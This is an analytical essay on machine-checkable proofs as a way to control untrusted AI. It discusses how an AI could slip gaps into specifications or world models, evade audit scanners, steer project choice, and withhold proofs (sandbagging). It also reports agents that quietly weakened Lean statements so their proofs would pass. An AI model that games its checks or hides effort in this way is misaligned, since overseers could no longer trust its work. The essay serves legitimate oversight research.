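For software, the main question is how well AI can turn plain-language requirements into specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 581 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, asking for specifications in Verus. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right. Other frontier models got 51.1% to 57.8%, often failing on problems for which they could write correct code.

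Not all of those failures are dangerous. A specification has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. The paper illustrates the possible mistakes with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is missing:

| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition forbids repeated numbers, which are allowed | The program may do anything on lists with repeats |
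| The precondition lets in unsorted lists | A correct program may fail verification |
| The postcondition accepts any position of the number | A program that returns the wrong position passes |
| The postcondition forbids −1 | A correct program fails verification |

The mistakes in the first and third rows let bad programs through, while those in the other two rows make the user lose some good work. The success rates combine all four kinds of mistake, so they overstate the danger to a user who mainly wants to avoid harm.

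Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured the danger more directly. They gave three models a requirement and a C program that did not meet it, without revealing the fault. Only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs received a specification that was well-formed and, as far as tests could show, faithful to the requirement. Most of the other specifications would not have led a user to accept the faulty program, because they had syntax errors or the program failed to verify against them. The verifier accepted the faulty program against 33 of the 727 well-formed specifications from GPT-5.5 (4.5%) and 83 of the 490 from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (17%).

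In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases, the specification seemed to follow the program's wrong behaviour, rather than merely being too weak to rule it out. This is a good reason to write the specification before anyone, human or AI, looks at the code. But the verifier often needs details that depend on the code, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats. When the program was correct, 9% of the specifications that models wrote from only the requirement and the function's inputs and outputs led to a successful verification, compared with 23% of those written from only the code. A user can get around this by settling the precondition and postcondition first and letting the AI add the other details later.

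A high verification rate can also hide the lack of a real specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating verified Python programs through Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but nothing about what the programs returned. The missing postconditions reflect the instructions more than the model's ability, since the example in the prompt had no postcondition either.

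The paper's own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another. Wrong specifications are the more likely cause, though a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some of these failures.

Results are even worse for TLA+, a language for describing systems of many communicating computers. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models and reports that at most 8.6% of their specifications were semantically correct. Models have much less TLA+ than ordinary code to learn from, so these results are probably a poor guide to other languages.

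In the invented comparison of proof checking with human review, 2% of specifications have a gap. If 10% did, the two methods would do equally well on accidental mistakes. The evidence is closer to 10%. Amster and colleagues report that when Tegmark and his co-authors read the specifications in their vericoding benchmark, they found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated. If a tenth of specifications had gaps and a hostile AI knew them all, it could get 1,000 bad outputs accepted in a batch of 10,000. People would presumably take more care over a specification they meant to rely on than over one of thousands in a benchmark, but 2% still looks optimistic for specifications that nobody has tested.

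### When the statement changes during the work

An AI that can't prove a statement may change it. Agents did this repeatedly while formalising a central part of MIP* = RE, a theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning two players who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the project, which took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines of Lean, all written by agents.

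Many early results compiled without establishing what the original paper claimed. One lemma should have constructed an object close to a given measurement, but the agents' version supplied an object in an unrelated one-dimensional space, which met the formal conditions but was useless for the next step. Another result should have proved that two expressions are equal, but an agent had defined the first to be the second. An early version of the main theorem included its own conclusion among its assumptions.

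Progress looked much better than it was. On 29 April 2026, only one explicit gap was left in the proofs, but 114 of the 283 planned definitions and results were still not fully formalised. Restoring the intended statements raised the number of gaps to ten before the agents closed them all. The project gradually introduced five checks:

- A scanner compares each theorem's assumptions with its conclusion and flags any assumption that looks too similar.
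- Another scanner looks for words such as "Bridge" and "Package", which agents tended to use in naming bundles of unproved assumptions.
- Maintainers reject a new helper structure unless somebody has shown how to construct it, used it in a necessary step, or recorded what remains to prove.
- An audit within Lean lists the axioms on which each theorem depends.
- A script searches for results that the plan marks as finished although their names or descriptions suggest otherwise.

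These checks worked on agents that were taking shortcuts, but an agent trying to deceive could get past the second scanner by choosing another name. The stronger protection came at the end, when one of the original paper's authors and the project team read the main theorem and every definition beneath it, down to Lean's primitives. The team also exported the statement and its definitions to a single file and used the comparator tool to confirm that the library proves exactly that statement.

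Sometimes the statement differs from the source because the source is wrong. The published theorem required a parameter k to be at least md, where m and d describe the test. If d is 0, this allows k to be 0, which makes the theorem false, so human supervisors approved a stricter condition. A correction like this looks just like an agent adding an assumption to make its job easier, so someone who understands the mathematics has to decide which it is.

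AI review of statements missed errors in an earlier project too. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, spent about 500 hours supervising Claude Opus 4.5 as it formalised results from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model generalises from its training data. Claude reviewed its own work over several rounds but missed three false statements. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve rises and falls. For the line y = x between 0 and 1, for example, a rectangle whose height is the line's value at the left edge has area 0, while the area under the line is 1/2. Claude kept failing to prove the three statements and proposed ever larger changes to the proofs, until a person constructed counterexamples.

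For control, a true statement that is weaker than the user intended is much worse than a false one, because the AI can prove it and nobody then has a reason to look at it again. With a sound checker, attempts to prove a false statement fail, which wastes time. The paper calls a successful proof of a false statement the most dangerous failure, but the three attempts it describes all failed.

### Ways to check a specification

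Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person review every statement before the AI tries to prove it, and again if the AI keeps failing. If the AI can't edit the approved statement, it can't weaken it later, but any mistakes the reviewer missed will still be there.

Agarwal and colleagues test specifications by turning them into ordinary programs and running them on examples. A good specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and rejects invalid or wrong ones. Some of their examples are "hacks", inputs that human competitors designed to break other people's solutions, and these exposed mistakes that the official tests had missed. But testing reveals a gap in a specification only if one of the examples falls into it.

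A second AI can search for such cases. According to Amster and colleagues, AlphaVerus includes a step that tries to write a trivial program that meets the specification, which should quickly find the empty-list trick. *VerusEval* (2026) also describes a test that detects vacuous specifications without a correct one for comparison.

**Comparing independent translations.** Two people or models can each formalise the same requirement, and a prover can try to show that the two versions allow exactly the same behaviour. If they differ, an example that only one version allows can show the user where to look. The method fails if both versions omit the same condition, which is quite likely when the requirement never mentions it.

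The claimcheck tool checks a specification by translating it back into English. One model writes the translation without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. The first model isn't shown the requirement because a reader who expects a sorting program may think a specification requires sorting when it demands only an ordered output. When Amster and colleagues let the translating model see the requirement, the share of mismatches the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

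With blind translation, the tool caught 94.5% of the mismatches in Dafny and 88.4% in Lean. A single model that saw both texts and a list of things to look for caught 92.3% in Dafny and 95.9% in Lean. The tool missed more bad Lean statements, but its overall score was higher because it raised fewer false alarms. A cautious user could run both and have a person check any statement that either one flags.

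Other AI reviewers have missed more errors or objected too often. The reviewer that Agarwal and colleagues tested missed 26% of the failures found by running the specifications. In the Lean audit, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but about three-quarters of its objections were wrong. Amster and colleagues tested only short statements, and the mismatches were mostly simple edits. An untrusted AI that drafts a specification could choose a gap that other models are likely to overlook.

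**Proving facts about the specification.** Call the sorting specification S, and write S(a, b) if it accepts the output b for the input a. The user can ask for proofs of statements such as these:

- S([3, 1, 3], [1, 3, 3]) is true.
- S([3, 1, 3], [ ]) is false.
- For every a, there is some b such that S(a, b).
- For all a, b and c, if S(a, b) and S(a, c), then b = c.

The last statement means that the specification allows only one output for each input. It is false if the specification requires only that the output be sorted, since [ ] and [5] would then both be acceptable for any input. An untrusted AI can supply all these proofs, because the checker still protects the user from invalid proofs. Mathematicians confirmed Mathlib's definition of the zeta function in a similar way. The user still has to choose which facts to ask for, and none of these four covers whether the program sends a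 copy of the list to a stranger.

### Is reading the specification really easier than reading the code?

The case for machine-checkable outputs relies on a page of specification being much easier for a person to read than a million lines of code. The specification can also stay the same when the code changes, so people don't have to reread it after every rewrite.

Even a short theorem can be hard to check, because it can depend on many layers of definitions. For the MIP* = RE result, an author of the original paper had to help judge them. Missing conditions are also hard to notice because readers check the ones on the page. The specification that demands only an ordered output has one condition, which is correct, so checking it doesn't reveal what is missing. Experts can miss problems in their own field, as happened with the theorem that failed for k = 0. One round of AI review may not be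 enough either, as Philipp's project showed.

How much reading a specification saves depends on what the program does. Sorting has a simple definition that doesn't depend on the method, and so does compiling a program without changing its meaning. A full specification of payroll software has to include every tax band, exemption and deadline, so it may be nearly as long as the program. Comparing the two mechanically still catches many mistakes, but somebody has to read at least one of them.

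Control doesn't always require a full specification. A company might tolerate payroll software that sometimes miscalculates a bonus, as long as it never pays anyone not on an approved list. That property can be short even if the program is huge. Specifying only such properties is the best answer to the objection that real specifications grow too long, although people still have to choose the right properties and carefully define terms such as "approved".

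The more serious objection is that the untrusted AI may also draft the specification. It would help a lot if people wrote the few properties that matter most and the AI wrote everything beneath them, because a wrong internal specification should make the main proof fail. But people will be tempted to let the AI draft the main properties too, and approve them after a quick look.

None of these studies measures how often people notice a gap that an AI has deliberately put in a specification. Researchers could plant gaps in some specifications and equally harmful faults in the corresponding code, then give separate groups of reviewers the same time to find them. If the people reading specifications found many more than the people reading code, that would support the central claim. If they found about as many, users would save reading time but gain little protection from a hostile author.

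## What does a proof establish about the physical world?

A proof can connect a program directly to its specification because both consist of symbols. To prove something about a physical object such as a pressure tank, someone has to describe it in mathematics first, and the proof is then about the description. One of Kang and Kim's four conditions on a safety proof is that the description fits the real system, and most of the disagreement about proofs for physical systems is about whether anyone can meet that condition.

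*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

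Let M be the set of histories that the world model allows while the AI's controller is running, and S the set of histories that the specification accepts. The verifier proves M ⊆ S, meaning that every history in M is also in S. The user wants R ⊆ S, where R is the set of histories that can really happen. This follows if R ⊆ M, that is, if the model allows every history that can really happen. But a proof of M ⊆ S does not show whether R ⊆ M.

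Dalrymple and colleagues include a version of this condition in their definition. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should allow too many possible effects rather than too few. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, in which case the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing.

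### A tank that must stay below 10 bar

Suppose an untrusted AI writes a controller for a gas tank that may burst above 10 bar. The world model has four rules:

- The controller reads the exact pressure once a second.
- The inlet valve opens or closes at once when the controller tells it to.
- While the inlet valve is open, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a second.
- While the valve is closed, the pressure does not rise.

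The tank starts empty, and the controller opens the valve only if the reading is 9 bar or less. The invariant is that the pressure is at most 9.5 bar. If the pressure is 9 bar or less, one second of filling raises it to at most 9.5. If it is between 9 and 9.5, the valve is closed and the pressure does not rise. So the pressure never exceeds 9.5 bar, and a proof checker can confirm this.

A real tank can still burst. If the gauge reads 1 bar too low, the controller keeps filling until the true pressure is 10 bar, and the last second can take it to 10.5. The valve might jam open, or the sun might warm the tank after the valve has closed. In a sealed tank, gas at an absolute pressure of 9.5 bar reaches about 10.5 bar when it warms from 17°C to 47°C. The proof is still valid in all three cases, because each breaks one of the model's rules.

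An engineer can deal with the gauge by making the model less exact, so that the reading may be wrong by up to e bar in either direction. The same argument then shows that the pressure never exceeds 9.5 + e, so the controller is safe for any error up to half a bar. Nobody needs to know the actual error or how likely different errors are. Such a model M is called a sound over-approximation because it contains everything in R and probably a lot more.

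To tolerate an error of 2 bar, the controller would have to stop filling at a reading of 7.5 bar, so the tank would hold less. If the model allows for too much error, no useful controller will pass.

For the jamming valve, a probability is more natural. If the valve jams at most once in a million closings and closes 100 times a day, the chance of a jam in a year is at most about 3.7%. A verifier can check that calculation, but the one-in-a-million figure has to come from testing valves.

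### Is the plan realistic?

Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it can't crash, or a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make smallpox. Either proof would be worth a lot of money, so their absence is some evidence that they are very hard to produce. This evidence is weaker than it was a few years ago, because proofs used to take years of expert labour and AI has made them much easier to write. But that doesn't help much if the hard part is writing the model of the physical world that the proof relies on.

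The difficulty in biology seems to be that there is no complete set of formal rules for what a new virus does to a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated ones. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of its starting state.

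Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used Python testing tool, makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He reads Tegmark and Omohundro as asking for proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans, and he thinks such a proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Omohundro answers that the rule can be much coarser. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would make nothing else. The proof would then only have to show that the machine compares strings correctly, which is quite feasible and requires no biology. But the board would still have to judge every sequence on the list, and a customer might order several permitted fragments and join them into something the board would never have allowed.

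Another reply is to model only some of the biology. To show that a virus can't infect people, it may be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, a far smaller problem than simulating a body. This test would reject some useful gene therapies, as cautious models tend to. It could also miss harm that occurs another way, such as DNA that makes a bacterium produce a toxin.

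Omohundro also thinks the sceptics have the argument backwards. In his view, a complex system without a safety proof is probably unsafe, and powerful AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses. That may well be true, but it is a reason to want a proof for a drone and doesn't supply the model that the proof needs.

Hatfield-Dodds's more general objection is that the framework moves the problem without solving it. Its supporters now have to convince him that the world model is accurate enough, and he would prefer them to spend the time listing threats and asking how each might arise. Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because people can read a world model and argue about each line, which they can't do with the billions of numbers in a neural network. (He also objects that those numbers are far too many to verify, but the tank proof covers only the controller the AI wrote.) As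 with specifications, the gain depends on the model's length. Anyone can review four rules about a tank, but a model of a national power grid might be as hard to review as the software that runs the grid.

Engineers have never had a complete description of a bridge either. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for models but a weaker one for proofs, since bridge builders mostly rely on approximate equations and generous safety margins.

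### What has ARIA's programme produced?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the framework into practice since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The programme is based on the belief, which Dalrymple (2023) set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, that people will eventually be able to build auditable models that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs.

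ARIA (2025) invited applications by 1 October for a single £18 million grant for machine learning research, then stopped the selection. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. He would probably have selected nobody. The money went to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs.

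ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser, and it is due to end in late 2027.

According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The page also describes SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, has built mathematical models of supply processes, and is now working on tools with industrial partners. This is useful groundwork, but the page describes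 no physical system that runs under a safety proof.

ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress rather than any failure to model physical systems, so the changes are not strong evidence against the original idea. Still, the programme has moved towards the area where world models are easiest to write. Formal methods have already had some success there. Ammann points to HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. However, those proofs were about software, and a helicopter with perfectly secure software can still crash.

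Physical systems remain a later goal. The toolkit is meant to handle both kinds of uncertainty in the tank example: the gauge error, which has a limit but no known probabilities, and the valve failure, which has a known rate.

### An experiment in which AI wrote the world model

In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI can write a world model in a setting where researchers can look up the truth. They used puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where players start without knowing the rules or the goal. Their system, which runs on Claude models, plays a game and writes its guesses about the rules as short Python programs. After each batch of moves, it rechecks every guess against every recorded move and must revise or withdraw any that fail before continuing. It then merges the guesses into a smaller set of rules and translates most of them into Lean.

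The learned rules were good enough for Lean to replay a winning run on all 183 levels of the 25 public games. In one game, eleven guesses about buttons turned out to be cases of one rule: pressing a button only rearranges the coloured tiles. So no sequence of presses can change how many tiles there are of each colour. If a level needs a yellow tile and has none, it can't be won, and the system can prove this without trying any moves.

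A proof that a level can't be won has the same form as a safety proof, because both rule out an outcome for every possible sequence of actions. For the main test, the researchers rearranged two levels of a game in which moves use up a budget. They first searched the game program exhaustively and found that winning required budgets of at least 19 and 36, so they set the budgets at 18 and 35.

One way to prove such a level impossible is to give every position w a number V(w) that meets two conditions:

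- V(w) ≤ cost of the move + V(w′) for every legal move from w to a new position w′
- V(w) ≤ 0 for every winning position

Summing the first condition along any winning sequence cancels the intermediate values and leaves V(start) ≤ total cost. If V(start) is 19, no sequence can win on a budget of 18. Lean only has to check the two conditions to prove this.

The system produced a valid Lean proof of impossibility in all six runs. Without the system, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra produced none in twelve runs. The comparison is uneven because only the full system received a Lean template and instructions to write a formal proof.

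Two of the six runs overestimated the smallest budget that allows a win because of a faulty rule. In one run, the system's rules omitted that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it, so it reported a minimum of 20 instead of 19. In the other, it attributed a failed shot to limited range when terrain had blocked it, and reported 47 instead of 36. Both proofs were valid and reached the right verdict, since the levels were impossible on their budgets of 18 and 35. But if the second budget had been 40, the same rules would have supported a valid proof that the level was impossible when it could be won.

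The researchers told the system only that there was an easier way to win. In each case, it found the faulty rule and wrote a new proof within four more attempts. The repair is impressive, but with a real tank, the first sign of a faulty rule might be an explosion.

Pan and colleagues also compared the proofs, including the two new ones, with what the game program does within each budget. Five of the six held for the game, some only after the researchers had extended them to cover moves that the models left out. The sixth did not hold, although it came from a run that had reported the correct cost of 19. The model from that run let the block collect fuel where the game does not, and missed a refund elsewhere. So a model can make a correct prediction and still be wrong in ways that matter to the proof.

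Finally, the researchers planted errors in three models and their proofs to see which errors two checking methods would detect. One method was a Python program that checks certificates, and the other combined Lean with a separate audit of the theorem statements.

| Planted error | Python checker | Lean and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Python and Lean versions of the model disagree | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
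| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous statement | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or wrong version of the model | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The audit, rather than Lean's kernel, caught the vacuous statements. Neither method caught any wrong rules, because neither compares the rules with the game. A better proof checker would also have caught none, since only playing the game can expose a wrong rule.

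### What could an untrusted AI get wrong unnoticed?

A world model that leaves out things that can happen is much more dangerous than one that allows things that can't. Leaving out real possibilities makes the proof easier, but its conclusion may be false of the world. When the model allows impossible events, the AI has a harder proof to write and the user may lose some useful work. In the instructions they gave their system, Pan and colleagues warn that a model stricter than the game is "the dangerous direction".

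An untrusted AI that helps write the model can therefore easily cheat by leaving something out. "While the valve is closed, the pressure does not rise" looks sensible to a reviewer and is usually true. An honest AI could easily write the same line, so finding the omission wouldn't reveal much about the AI's motives.

The AI could also describe the wrong object. Ammann notes that people who receive a proof need good reason to believe it is about their actual system. A proof about the valve in the manufacturer's drawings does not apply if someone has since fitted a different one.

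Comparing the model with data will catch any rule that the data contradict. But a year of readings from a tank that never got warmer than 30°C can't show what happens at 47°C, because two models can fit all of those readings and still give different predictions for that temperature.

Estimating how often rare events happen takes an enormous amount of data, even when conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. It would take about three million clean miles to be 95% confident. Dalrymple and colleagues add that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they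 are used to them, which would make the old data a poor guide.

Such rates mean little against an AI that knows of a condition the model omits and can cause that condition, and the same is true for bugs in a proof checker.

Who collects the data also matters. In the game experiment, the system chose its own moves, and its rules only had to match the recorded moves. Nothing suggests that it avoided moves that might contradict its rules, but a hostile AI could do so and would then pass every recheck. Someone other than the AI should choose at least some of the experiments.

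An AI may fail to find an error in a model even when it is trying to. Pan and colleagues planted one wrong rule at a time in an accurate model of a game and asked Claude to find a move in the real game that contradicted the model. On the easier level, with 50 moves per run, Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs, hardly better than random play, which succeeded in 12. Claude succeeded in 29 runs when given a list of the rules that the proof depended on, and in only 30 when told exactly which rule was wrong. On the harder level, with 5,000 moves per run, it succeeded in 5 of 21 runs even when told which rule was wrong. An AI trying to hide an error would presumably choose one that is harder to find than those the researchers planted.

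The list of rules is still a useful precaution that takes little effort. Lean can show which definitions a proof uses, so people can focus their experiments on those. They can also widen the limits on anything they can't measure well, as with the gauge.

Another precaution is to keep comparing the model with reality after the system is running. Ammann describes designs in which a monitor checks for observations that the model rules out, and a simpler backup controller can take over. There is some evidence that learned rules can detect such mismatches. When Pan and colleagues changed how one game responds to clicks, the rules learned from the original version rejected all 4,031 transitions they recorded. But the change was very conspicuous, since each click altered 110 or 146 screen cells instead of 38.

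A monitor helps only if there is time to act. If the tank's valve jams when the controller tries to close it, the pressure may already be 10 bar at the next reading. Closing the valve at 8.5 bar instead of 9 would leave a second to open a relief valve. There is no similar chance to recover once a DNA synthesis machine has made a dangerous sequence and somebody has taken the DNA away.

The monitor also needs its own source of information. If the gauge reads 1 bar too low, the true pressure can reach 10.5 bar while the display shows 9.5, the highest value the model allows. A monitor that relied on the same gauge would report that everything was going according to the proof.

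## What can an AI still influence when every output is correct?

Even if the proof checkers are sound, every statement means what people intended, and every world model fits the world, an untrusted AI could still do a lot of harm to a research programme. Progress also depends on which correct outputs people get, and a year spent proving theorems about unimportant questions would be wasted. The AI can influence what people get by choosing which problems to work on and how, by choosing among outputs that all meet the specification, and by not trying very hard.

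### Ten projects and three theorems

A company might have ten candidate projects for making its next AI system safer but only enough computing power for three. If it lets an untrusted AI choose, the AI could return a valid theorem for each project it picks and still leave out the one that would have revealed a serious fault in the new system.

The checker accepts all three proofs, and a better checker wouldn't help. Suppose a second company is identical except that its project 7 is worthless, and the AI there submits the same three statements and proofs. A checker works only from what it receives, so it must give the same result at both companies, although the AI's choice was bad at one and harmless at the other.

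The company could give the checker a value for each project and require the AI to pick the three highest. A program could easily confirm that the AI followed this rule. But somebody has to supply the values, and people who knew them wouldn't need an AI to choose. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which describes an automated research loop for a four-legged robot, similarly argues that the number such a loop tries to improve doesn't show which directions to abandon or which results deserve a closer look.

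Leaving out project 7 is also poor evidence of bad intent. There are 120 ways to choose three projects from ten, and 84 of them leave out project 7, so an AI that chose at random would miss it 70% of the time. AI systems with no hidden aim also choose badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that settled on a research direction well before the evidence justified it.

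### Who chooses the direction now?

People still mostly decide what to research. *rTaste* (2026), a study of AI agents' research judgement, cites an assessment by the research organisation METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that people still set the high-level directions, but they expect this to change soon because each human decision slows down a process that AI has otherwise made fast. By Anthropic's own measure, AI already "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that agents do most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. In an experiment in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people supplied only one or two sentences about the research area, and the agent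 wrote its own candidate questions and selected one.

People can also lose much of their real influence over a decision while keeping the formal power to make it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. How much of that was due to the agent depends on how often they would have chosen that option anyway. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research director who drops a promising safety programme after reading an AI's summary. Everything in the summary is true, but it doesn't mention that the programme's problem has a solution.

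That story is hypothetical, and the trial concerned individual choices. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI with a hidden aim could hold back a whole research programme while submitting only valid work. The worry that it could rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence, although each step is plausible.

### Choosing among valid outputs

Even a good specification usually allows more than one output. Suppose a hospital asks for a weekly rota in which every ward has enough nurses and nobody works more than 40 hours. Thousands of rotas may qualify, and a program can easily check that the AI's rota is one of them. The AI could still give all the night shifts to the same few people. The hospital can add a rule against that, but the AI will then choose among the rotas that remain.

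An AI has even more choices to make when it writes software. Anthropic says that people using its coding tool, Claude Code, decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. Two programs can meet the same specification but differ in how easy they are to maintain or which outside suppliers they depend on.

The hospital could take away the AI's choice by adding a tie-breaking rule, such as accepting only the valid rota that comes first in a fixed order. The AI then has to prove that no valid rota comes earlier, which may be much harder than finding a valid one. Picking at random from several valid rotas is easier, but doesn't help much if the AI supplied all of them.

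An AI's choice among valid proofs of a theorem is often harmless. If people only want to know whether a statement is true, any valid proof will do. The choice matters more if they plan to learn from the method, since the AI could pick a proof that teaches them nothing they can use elsewhere.

### When no proof arrives

When the AI returns no proof, the user can't tell whether it tried, so its failure is weaker evidence that no proof exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a proof exists, and an honest AI finds 80% of the proofs that exist. If an honest AI returns no proof, the chance that one exists drops to about 17%. If there is a 10% chance that the AI is withholding every proof it could find, the chance drops only to about 22%. If the user knew that the AI was withholding, the chance would stay at 50%, because the failure would be no evidence.

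If people only mildly suspect an AI, its failure to solve a problem is still some evidence that the problem has no solution. An AI that works hard on nearly everything but holds back on a few problems is harder to deal with, because its excellent record elsewhere would make people more confident that those few have no solution.

Training probably reduces this kind of behaviour without removing it. In 2025, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o3 model for several kinds of covert action, including deliberate underperformance, and found that special training cut the rate of such actions from 13% to 0.4%. A company can also mix in problems for which it already has unpublished proofs and see how many the AI solves. This works only if the AI can't tell those problems from the others.

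Machine-checkable work has one advantage here. If a company asks several AI systems to prove the same statement, it needs only one of them to try hard and succeed, because a valid proof holds whatever the others output.

### An objection from 2023

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) briefly considered and rejected machine-checkable proofs in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which is about AI models that only predict text. If a user asks such a model for an extraordinarily good piece of safety research, it may predict that the most likely author is a hostile superintelligent AI, and write what that AI would write. The user might demand a machine-checkable proof, in the hope that no valid output could do harm. Hubinger and colleagues doubted this would work because people knew how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI, and because any verification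 method would probably have weaknesses, especially if a person ever saw the output.

The claim about how little people can verify is now the most outdated. AI agents have since produced machine-checked proofs for large parts of a working compiler. OpenAI also used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents wrote. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that publicly available models now prove minor theorems that working mathematicians can use.

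People could check formal proofs long before 2023, but AI has made them much easier to produce, so far more mathematics and software can now be checked this way. The objection still holds for a research plan or a judgement about which risk matters most.

The prediction about weaknesses has held up well. Bugs were found in Lean in 2026, though its developers have repaired the known ones. The effects of a valid output on the people who read it are harder to assess. An output can do harm simply by being correct. For example, anyone can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, and publishing those factors could expose somebody's encryption key. A correct output can also mislead, because the checker doesn't evaluate the comments and suggestive names that a proof file may contain, or the explanation that the AI will often add.

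Hubinger and colleagues assume that looking at a model's prediction of what a hostile superintelligence would say is "always fatal". This is a cautious working assumption that no experiment supports. People have read plenty of AI-written mathematics without obvious harm, but this is weak evidence against the assumption, because none of it is known to come from a hostile system smarter than its readers.

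### Reducing the AI's influence

The most direct remedy is for people to decide in advance what they want proved. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that safety teams list the research agendas they want automated researchers to pursue before those researchers are available. If people list ten projects and the AI returns only three theorems, they can at least see that seven are missing, whereas a list written by the AI may leave out the important project.

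If people choose the research directions, they may choose worse than the AI would. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Agents that started from human ideas did no better than those that started from their own. According to Anthropic's summary, 28 experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced methods that did worse than the best AI ones. But eight hours isn't long for research, and public tests already existed for all ten problems. The paper warns that new or rare failures have no such tests, and for those the choice of direction matters most.

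People also have their own biases. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists rate an AI's ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true if the ideas resemble their own.

**Asking several unrelated systems for proposals.** If three systems each picked three of the ten projects at random, the chance that all of them missed number 7 would be 0.7³, or about 34%. Real systems are probably less independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared data and training processes may make the work of AI systems more correlated than that of people. A common formula treats n advisers whose judgements have an average correlation of ρ as worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent advisers. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) studied predictions about which version of a web page would do better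 in a trial. Sixteen votes from language models were worth about two independent votes. Fifteen human experts had a correlation of 0.54, which makes them worth about 1.8 independent experts, and their predictions were no better than chance.

The result is a good reason not to count votes, although web pages are very different from safety research. Several systems are more useful for adding proposals to the list. A single adviser that doesn't share the others' hidden aim can add project 7, even if its taste is much like theirs. The company then pays for more computing, and people have more proposals to read.

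A user can also keep the checked object and throw away everything the AI said about it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows why this might help, though it tested AI judges rather than people. A false claim attached to a piece of work could change the judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. But suppressing the effect of such claims also removed helpful corrections.

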